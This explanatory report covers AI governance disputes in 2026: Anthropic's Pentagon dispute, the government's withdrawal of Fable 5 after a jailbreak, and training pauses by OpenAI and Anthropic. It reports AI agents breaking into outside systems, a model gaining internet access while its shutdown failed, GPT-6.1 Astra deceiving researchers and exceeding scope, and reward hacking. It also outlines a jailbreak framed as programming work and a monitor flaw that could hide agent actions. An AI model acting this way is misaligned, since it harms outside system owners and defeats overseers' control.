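Anthropic evidently survived. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The lost agreement was worth at most about 0.25% of that sum. A smaller company with the same principles might have gone bankrupt or given in. Anthropic may also have gained customers and recruits who admired its refusal, though there are no public figures on how many. Even with such gains, the refusal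 was still risky, because on 26 February its executives could not have known that a court would block most of the penalties a month later.

### What the department's other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic at their February meeting that the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. By then, xAI had agreed to let the department use its models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. The company has announced no exceptions like Anthropic's.

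OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the president's order against Anthropic. It said it had three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions about people. The contract terms it published were more qualified. They allow the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and they rule out using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

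That condition makes a large difference because the department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. If the policy allows a weapon to choose its own targets, the published clause does not forbid using OpenAI's model to direct it, whereas Anthropic's restriction would. OpenAI says its contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the department could not loosen the limit later by rewriting its own rules. Outsiders cannot fully check this because OpenAI published only extracts.

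OpenAI relied more on technical protection. It supplies its models only through the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a weapon. It also kept control of its safety filters and assigned staff with security clearance to the work. A filter can stop a forbidden request, which Anthropic's contract could not do by itself. In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He may be right that officials could get round the filters, but he was writing about a rival that had just gained from his company's loss.

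After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added a stronger clause in early March stating that its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". OpenAI also said that the clause covers tracking people with commercially bought data, which was one of Anthropic's main worries. The word "intentionally" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target. Even so, the change suggests that the publicity around Anthropic's refusal helped improve another company's terms.

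Google had abandoned a more general restriction before this dispute began. In 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the promise from its published principles in February 2025. *The Information* reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the department use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported contract, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Google has not published the contract, so the report is the only public evidence of these terms.

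In May the department announced further agreements for its classified networks with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. By then it could obtain advanced AI from several companies on terms that Anthropic had refused. Some of Anthropic's concerns appear in rivals' contracts, especially in OpenAI's clause on surveillance, but no rival's published terms include Anthropic's unconditional ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

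A customer needs only one willing supplier of adequate quality. Suppose four companies can each meet the department's needs, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the department has a 59% chance of finding a supplier. In practice, the decisions are not independent. One company's refusal may encourage the others to refuse, but the chance to take over its contract gives them a reason to accept. Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google did not share their employers' position and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

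Anthropic's refusal may still have had some practical effect. The department kept relying on Claude during the war with Iran, after the talks had collapsed, which suggests that replacing it took time. A restriction that only one company keeps can delay the prohibited use while the customer switches suppliers, and can delay it longer if rivals' models are worse. No public evidence shows that the department has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct lethal weapons autonomously. But much of this work is classified, and the suppliers that accepted broader terms have published little that would let outsiders check.

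## When the government overrides a company's release decision

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after testing it with the government's help. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it worldwide. In the Pentagon dispute the government had wanted looser limits on Claude, but this time it wanted fewer people to use it.

### A testing institute without legal powers

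The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". The centre's work stayed much the same, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

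Companies take part in CAISI's assessments voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, but Congress had not given it a permanent legal basis.

The White House began to consider a larger role in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. An early draft of an executive order would have required review before release, and a later one would have given the government access to a model for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

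President Trump signed a milder version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it, and choose those partners with officials.

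The order imposes duties only on agencies, so a developer that declines to take part breaks none of its rules. The section on new models says that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, but another section preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Trump had therefore not ruled out requiring a licence under those laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department did so.

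### Three days on the market

Anthropic made two products from one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for everyone and had the strongest filters Anthropic had ever used. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks.

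A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected. Anthropic itself says it received explicit approval, but both claims come from the company's side.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before Fable came out, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides and on reports in the *Washington Post*. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it withdrew a telecommunications company's access when officials asked, but the NSA was still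 pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

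The two sides disagree about the morning of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours urging Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side describes a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a recall, and American citizens in the United States could have kept their access. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so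 it switched the models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

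### Why both sides could cite the tests

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to accept a request it would normally refuse by presenting it as ordinary programming work. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Fable's safeguards were supposed to prevent users from accessing the underlying model's hacking skills, but friendly researchers had bypassed some of those safeguards within days. An official could reasonably conclude that hostile researchers might do the same and go further.

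Anthropic could reply that the testers had looked hardest for a universal jailbreak and that Amazon had not found one either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, jailbreaking Fable gave an attacker nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

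Both sides could be right about the tests. Suppose a model has 500 possible narrow jailbreaks, and testers have a 98% chance of finding and closing each one. About ten would survive, and the chance of none surviving is about 1 in 24,000. Almost any amount of testing would leave something for the next team to find, so the question was how serious a finding had to be to justify withdrawing the model, and nobody had agreed on that before the launch.

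Most outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and concluded that the technique did not unlock the model's most dangerous skills. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her view that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defending software, because programmers must be able to ask for repairs. Anthropic had asked her for the review, so she was not a neutral reviewer. But about 100 security professionals, including some at companies such as Google and Nvidia, made a similar argument in an open letter. They accepted that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were unique in this.

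Some people outside the administration shared its concern. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the debate, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' potential reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Assessors would score each jailbreak on four questions.

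| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with? | A single software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort does an attack take? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | The technique works on the first or second try |
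| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. They may then raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop and assign level 0.

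Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate level 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon jailbreak would presumably also rate level 0 by Anthropic's own measurements, however easy it was to use. The draft would thus have settled the dispute in favour of the company that led the drafting. The rule is still sensible, because a recall protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from another model. But it also makes the rating of a jailbreak of one company's model depend on what its rivals have released. If several developers sell models that can find a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in the next model rates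 low, even if the world was safer before any of those models were released.

A severity level alone also does not determine when to withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises to begin applying countermeasures immediately, but it does not promise to take the model offline.

### The government's and Amazon's accounts

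In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest public explanation from a named official. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's role. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and that letters of this kind did not require such a review.

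According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the later repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department acted against a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly. The two accounts are still compatible if CAISI thought the underlying model was too dangerous even with excellent safeguards, or if it formed its view of the safeguards only after the order.

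Unnamed officials put more weight on Anthropic's conduct. One source told Axios that the government would never have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also claim that Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order. The order placed no duty on developers and agencies had not yet designed the framework, so this claim is weak as a legal charge, though it may be fair as a complaint about attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic first responded that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

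An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not disclose those conversations. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the risk. It is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

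The jailbreak also does not explain the whole order. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well, although Anthropic supplied it only to trusted partners and had deliberately given it fewer safeguards. A way round Fable's filters was therefore little reason to take Mythos 5 from those partners. The earlier dispute over foreign partners fits this part of the order better. It also better fits the sequence in which access returned, with selected American organisations regaining Mythos before the public regained Fable.

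### An order by private letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

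Neither ground fits easily. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet, without handing over the program, is not an export. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But under the department's rules, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

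An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress also raised questions, including in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A week after the lawsuit, the department lifted the order, whose legal basis was still in dispute.

In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions, and the company had only hours to answer a charge it had heard about in conversations. In a real emergency, officials might have to act before hearing from the company, but they could still state their evidence within days and let someone independent review it.

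### What the new filter cost users

Anthropic ended the standoff with a filter trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells users when this happens.

The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable already blocked many of these because Anthropic had set its filters to refuse anything that did not look clearly safe, with a wider margin than for any earlier model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports complaints within days of the relaunch. Some users found coding tasks more restricted, and others could not get answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic acknowledged the coding problem and promised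 to improve the filter.

Anthropic did not announce how many more harmless requests the filter blocks, but even a small increase affects many people. Suppose programmers send a million harmless requests a day and attackers send 100 harmful ones. If the filter blocks 3% of the harmless requests instead of 2%, it interrupts another 10,000 a day. Even if it also stopped all 100 harmful requests, it would block 100 more harmless requests for each.

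The filter's benefit may be even smaller, because attackers it redirects to Opus 4.8 might get much the same help there. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that can find the flaws in Amazon's report. If Anthropic's tests are right, users now have a worse product for very little extra protection. If the government was right that the jailbreak gave access to something more dangerous, the filter closed only one way of reaching it. In either case, the filter doesn't seem to justify 18 days without the model.

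### A failed test or an unfair procedure

One argument that voluntary testing failed is that thousands of hours of work did not settle whether Fable was safe to release. The government had taken part, yet within days it treated the model as a threat to national security. Developers and officials had agreed to look for jailbreaks but had not agreed on what to do when they found one, and a programme like that leaves the hardest decision until everyone is under the most pressure.

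The technical facts better support the view that the tests worked. The testers reported no universal jailbreak, and Amazon's finding did not contradict them. Anthropic had also warned at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The government had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but it accepted one new filter and promises of closer cooperation. This suggests that either the danger was limited or officials cared more about Anthropic's cooperation than about this weakness.

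The main gap in this argument is that the government has not published the evaluation Kessler mentioned, which might contain evidence about Mythos that would justify the order. Without it, the better-supported conclusion is that testing did as much as it could be expected to do and the government overrode the release without a fair procedure. Better testing alone would not have prevented the override, because the dispute was about how much risk to accept, and the law had given no one, including CAISI, a clear way to decide that.

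To restore access to its models, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for federal testing. These commitments are useful, and some extend work the company was already doing. But Anthropic made them while its most important products were offline or restricted, so they are better evidence of the government's bargaining power than of the company's willingness to be tested.

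### GPT-5.6 and the releases that followed

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, when Fable had been offline for two weeks. It released them first to about 20 organisations, whose names it gave to the government. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did this at the government's request, and warns that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July after the administration approved, according to Quartz (2026).

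OpenAI mentioned no legal order, so the preview was formally voluntary. But it had just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market, and it risked the same treatment if it refused. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A request backed by such a threat is close to a requirement, though OpenAI never tested whether the government would carry out the threat.

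OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales to the delay, far less than it would have lost under an open-ended ban. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. He also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding. A shareholding would give the government a financial interest in the success of a company whose products it reviews, and in the failure of that company's rivals.

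GPT-5.6 could have had the same problem as Fable. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks, and it planned to deal with other jailbreaks as they were found. If an outside researcher had found a narrow jailbreak on the second day, OpenAI would have had no agreed standard to appeal to either.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says it covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports for DIGITIMES that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House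 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI began releasing Astra that month. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether such a release followed the framework, or what the government and the companies had agreed to do if the tests found a problem.

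## Who can stop training or a release, and when they did

Anthropic took Fable offline because of a letter from the commerce secretary, but usually only the developer's own executives, directors and engineers can stop a model. Before a release, outsiders may not know the model exists. A safety framework sets out when insiders should stop. Whether they can do so against the chief executive's wishes depends largely on who appointed them and who can dismiss them.

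### Who appoints and dismisses the decision-makers

Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. The Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares and Microsoft about 27%, but only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also dismiss them. The directors can dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, so shareholders cannot replace them.

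The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order stronger safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's framework would permit the release. OpenAI accepted this in talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California before the restructuring. It also agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety. The committee's formal power is strong, but the Foundation's board chooses its members, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of that board's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The main exception was the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results, has less power because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can reject their advice.

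At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decision. Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and both he and Amodei are founders of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

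Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share listing on 26 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special "Class F" share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take charge only once enough founders have left, and he considers it a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. If he is right, trustees who wanted to stop a model against the founders' wishes would need the support of many employees.

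Google DeepMind has no comparable foundation or trust. It belongs to Alphabet, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold enough votes to replace the board. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for more independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Committees of senior staff review DeepMind's models for safety. If a committee rejected a model and Pichai disagreed, the committee would have no independent body to appeal to, and the public might never learn of the dispute.

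### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had almost complete formal power in 2023. The non-profit's board controlled the business, and investors had no votes, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

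By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

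The law firm WilmerHale, in an inquiry for the new board, later confirmed that OpenAI's directors had acted within their authority. But the directors could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft could offer them the same work on the same kind of computers.

The role of safety in the dispute is less clear. WilmerHale found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true if the directors did not object to a particular product but felt unable to supervise someone whose reports they did not trust. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's inquiry, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

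Dismissing a popular chief executive is also a much harsher step than postponing a launch. Few employees would resign over a three-week delay. The crisis therefore does not show that a board would lose every dispute over a model, though it suggests that directors need staff support before they overrule the chief executive.

A few months earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had made a safety promise that depended entirely on its executives. It set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2% of the new total.

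People familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told reporters in 2024 that executives had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that it never came close to receiving the promised amount. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The company had published no schedule for providing the computing power, so it had not clearly missed a deadline. But it dissolved the team that same month, ten months into the four-year commitment, leaving no one to claim the rest.

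### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training and testing in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. Anthropic then examined its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with a Claude model in August. The companies explain their responses in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). Much of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

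| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The July break-ins and signs that Astra was dangerous in cybersecurity | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Stricter isolation and monitoring, more evidence of safe behaviour | METR investigated the break-ins |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | The incidents with Claude models | Running again by 31 August | Better monitoring and new rules for outside testers | Planned review by METR |
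| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same incidents | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August | New monitoring or a manual review | Planned review by METR |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access on 20 September | 11 days | Repairs and no live internet access | METR and Redwood Research reviewed some safeguards but did not verify the repairs |
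| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in the company's own tests | Cancelled, with a successor released on 17 November | Not applicable | None announced |

OpenAI's August account describes a broader stop in the first days after the July break-ins, when the company halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls while the largest was on hold.

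Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed it was not simply reacting to the break-ins. OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down because Astra, a model not involved in the break-ins, seemed close to the Critical level in cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards even during development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

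OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The company estimates that its new, ongoing monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, so a task that occupies 1,000 chips would need roughly another 200. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and for tests involving tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

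Neither company's account names the person or committee that ordered the August pauses. But when OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the company's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule requires the people who want to continue to show that nothing is wrong, and it allows staff to stop a training run without first persuading an executive.

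OpenAI's arrangements for stopping a model failed in September. The monitoring system raised the alarm 15 minutes after a model gained internet access, but the automatic shutdown did not work, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The model kept running for another two and a half hours, five times as long as the 30 minutes the teams were supposed to have. Even when nobody overrules a safety team, its formal power to stop a model is of little use if the shutdown mechanism is unreliable.

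During the 11-day pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own research environments and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI announced the restart more than three weeks later, so the public could not object beforehand.

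Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined parts of the same systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October, they reported several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed everything affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this. The public had only OpenAI's own answer to the most important question, which was whether it was safe to resume training.

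OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will restore wider access when better safeguards "justify" it, but has not explained what those safeguards would be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that a company acting alone would gain enough safety from cutting its data centres off from the internet to justify the burden. He thought it would effectively mean moving research teams into the data centres, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports. OpenAI's measure is less drastic than the one he described. OpenAI was also not entirely alone, because Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

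### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

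GPT-6.1 Astra is not known to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and no government ordered the company to withhold it. This makes the cancellation better evidence of restraint than the August pause. There was a commercial argument for cancelling, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. But OpenAI could have released the model with a warning and improved it later, as software companies often do.

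Cancelling the model probably cost OpenAI a moderate amount. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so the company lost only the extra income that a better version would have earned. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If it replaced the cancelled model, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned release date in October.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may need even closer supervision. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and it was the company's first publicly released model rated High for its ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. Cancelling one version therefore delayed more dangerous capabilities only briefly, though the company may have used the time to make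 the model more obedient.

### Restraint or damage control

Both companies gave up research time without an order from a court or regulator. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, as quoted by SmarterX. Toner, who had helped to dismiss him three years earlier, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing AI development means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and does not require a fixed delay. In February, Anthropic had dropped its written commitment to pause, so it was under no such commitment when it closed its training environments in the summer.

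OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August, so neither gave the other a clear advantage. When OpenAI stopped again for 11 days in September, Anthropic had already restarted most of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore risked losing more ground to a rival than it had during its two-week pause in August, which makes the September pause stronger evidence that it is willing to stop training despite commercial pressure.

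Anthropic's actions earlier in the year are the best evidence that a company can act before outsiders are harmed. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to exploit flaws in its training to collect rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of them, and it did not use those again until they were repaired. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features until the teams met set security goals.

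This evidence warrants caution. Anthropic described these measures in August, when it needed to show that it took safety seriously. Cheating in training also makes a model less useful, so the company had a commercial reason to prevent it. During the freeze, it stopped changing the environments, which is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training. Still, the measures came months before the July disclosures, and Anthropic lost research time and new products because of them.

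The argument that the companies were doing damage control rests on how little they had done to prevent the break-ins. Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the correct configuration of each test environment. It reviewed only samples of most tests, after they had finished. In August, within weeks of the incidents, it built a system that could recognise and immediately block an attempted escape. It could probably have done so in the spring, with a similar delay. In a later report on the incidents, Anthropic also acknowledged that its checks before release had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

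Before the break-ins, OpenAI did not monitor all training and tests involving tools, but concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Since July, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Most could not have influenced the decision to run the agents, and some may not have known about the activity until OpenAI wrote to them.

The Australian government was one of those that learned of an incident late, because OpenAI delayed telling the authorities. The company's models had reached Australian government websites during internal training and testing, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that its response had been inadequate, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. Outsiders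 cannot press for a pause over an incident they do not know about, so the delay also let OpenAI keep control over when that pressure would begin.

The August pauses look mainly like a response to harm. Both companies could have added the missing protections earlier, but they did so only after their models had entered other people's systems. The cancelled release and Anthropic's spring measures are better examples of restraint, because the companies acted on their own findings. OpenAI's September pause falls in between. The company had stronger controls by then, but they had just failed, and continuing would have been hard to defend after a summer of public alarm.

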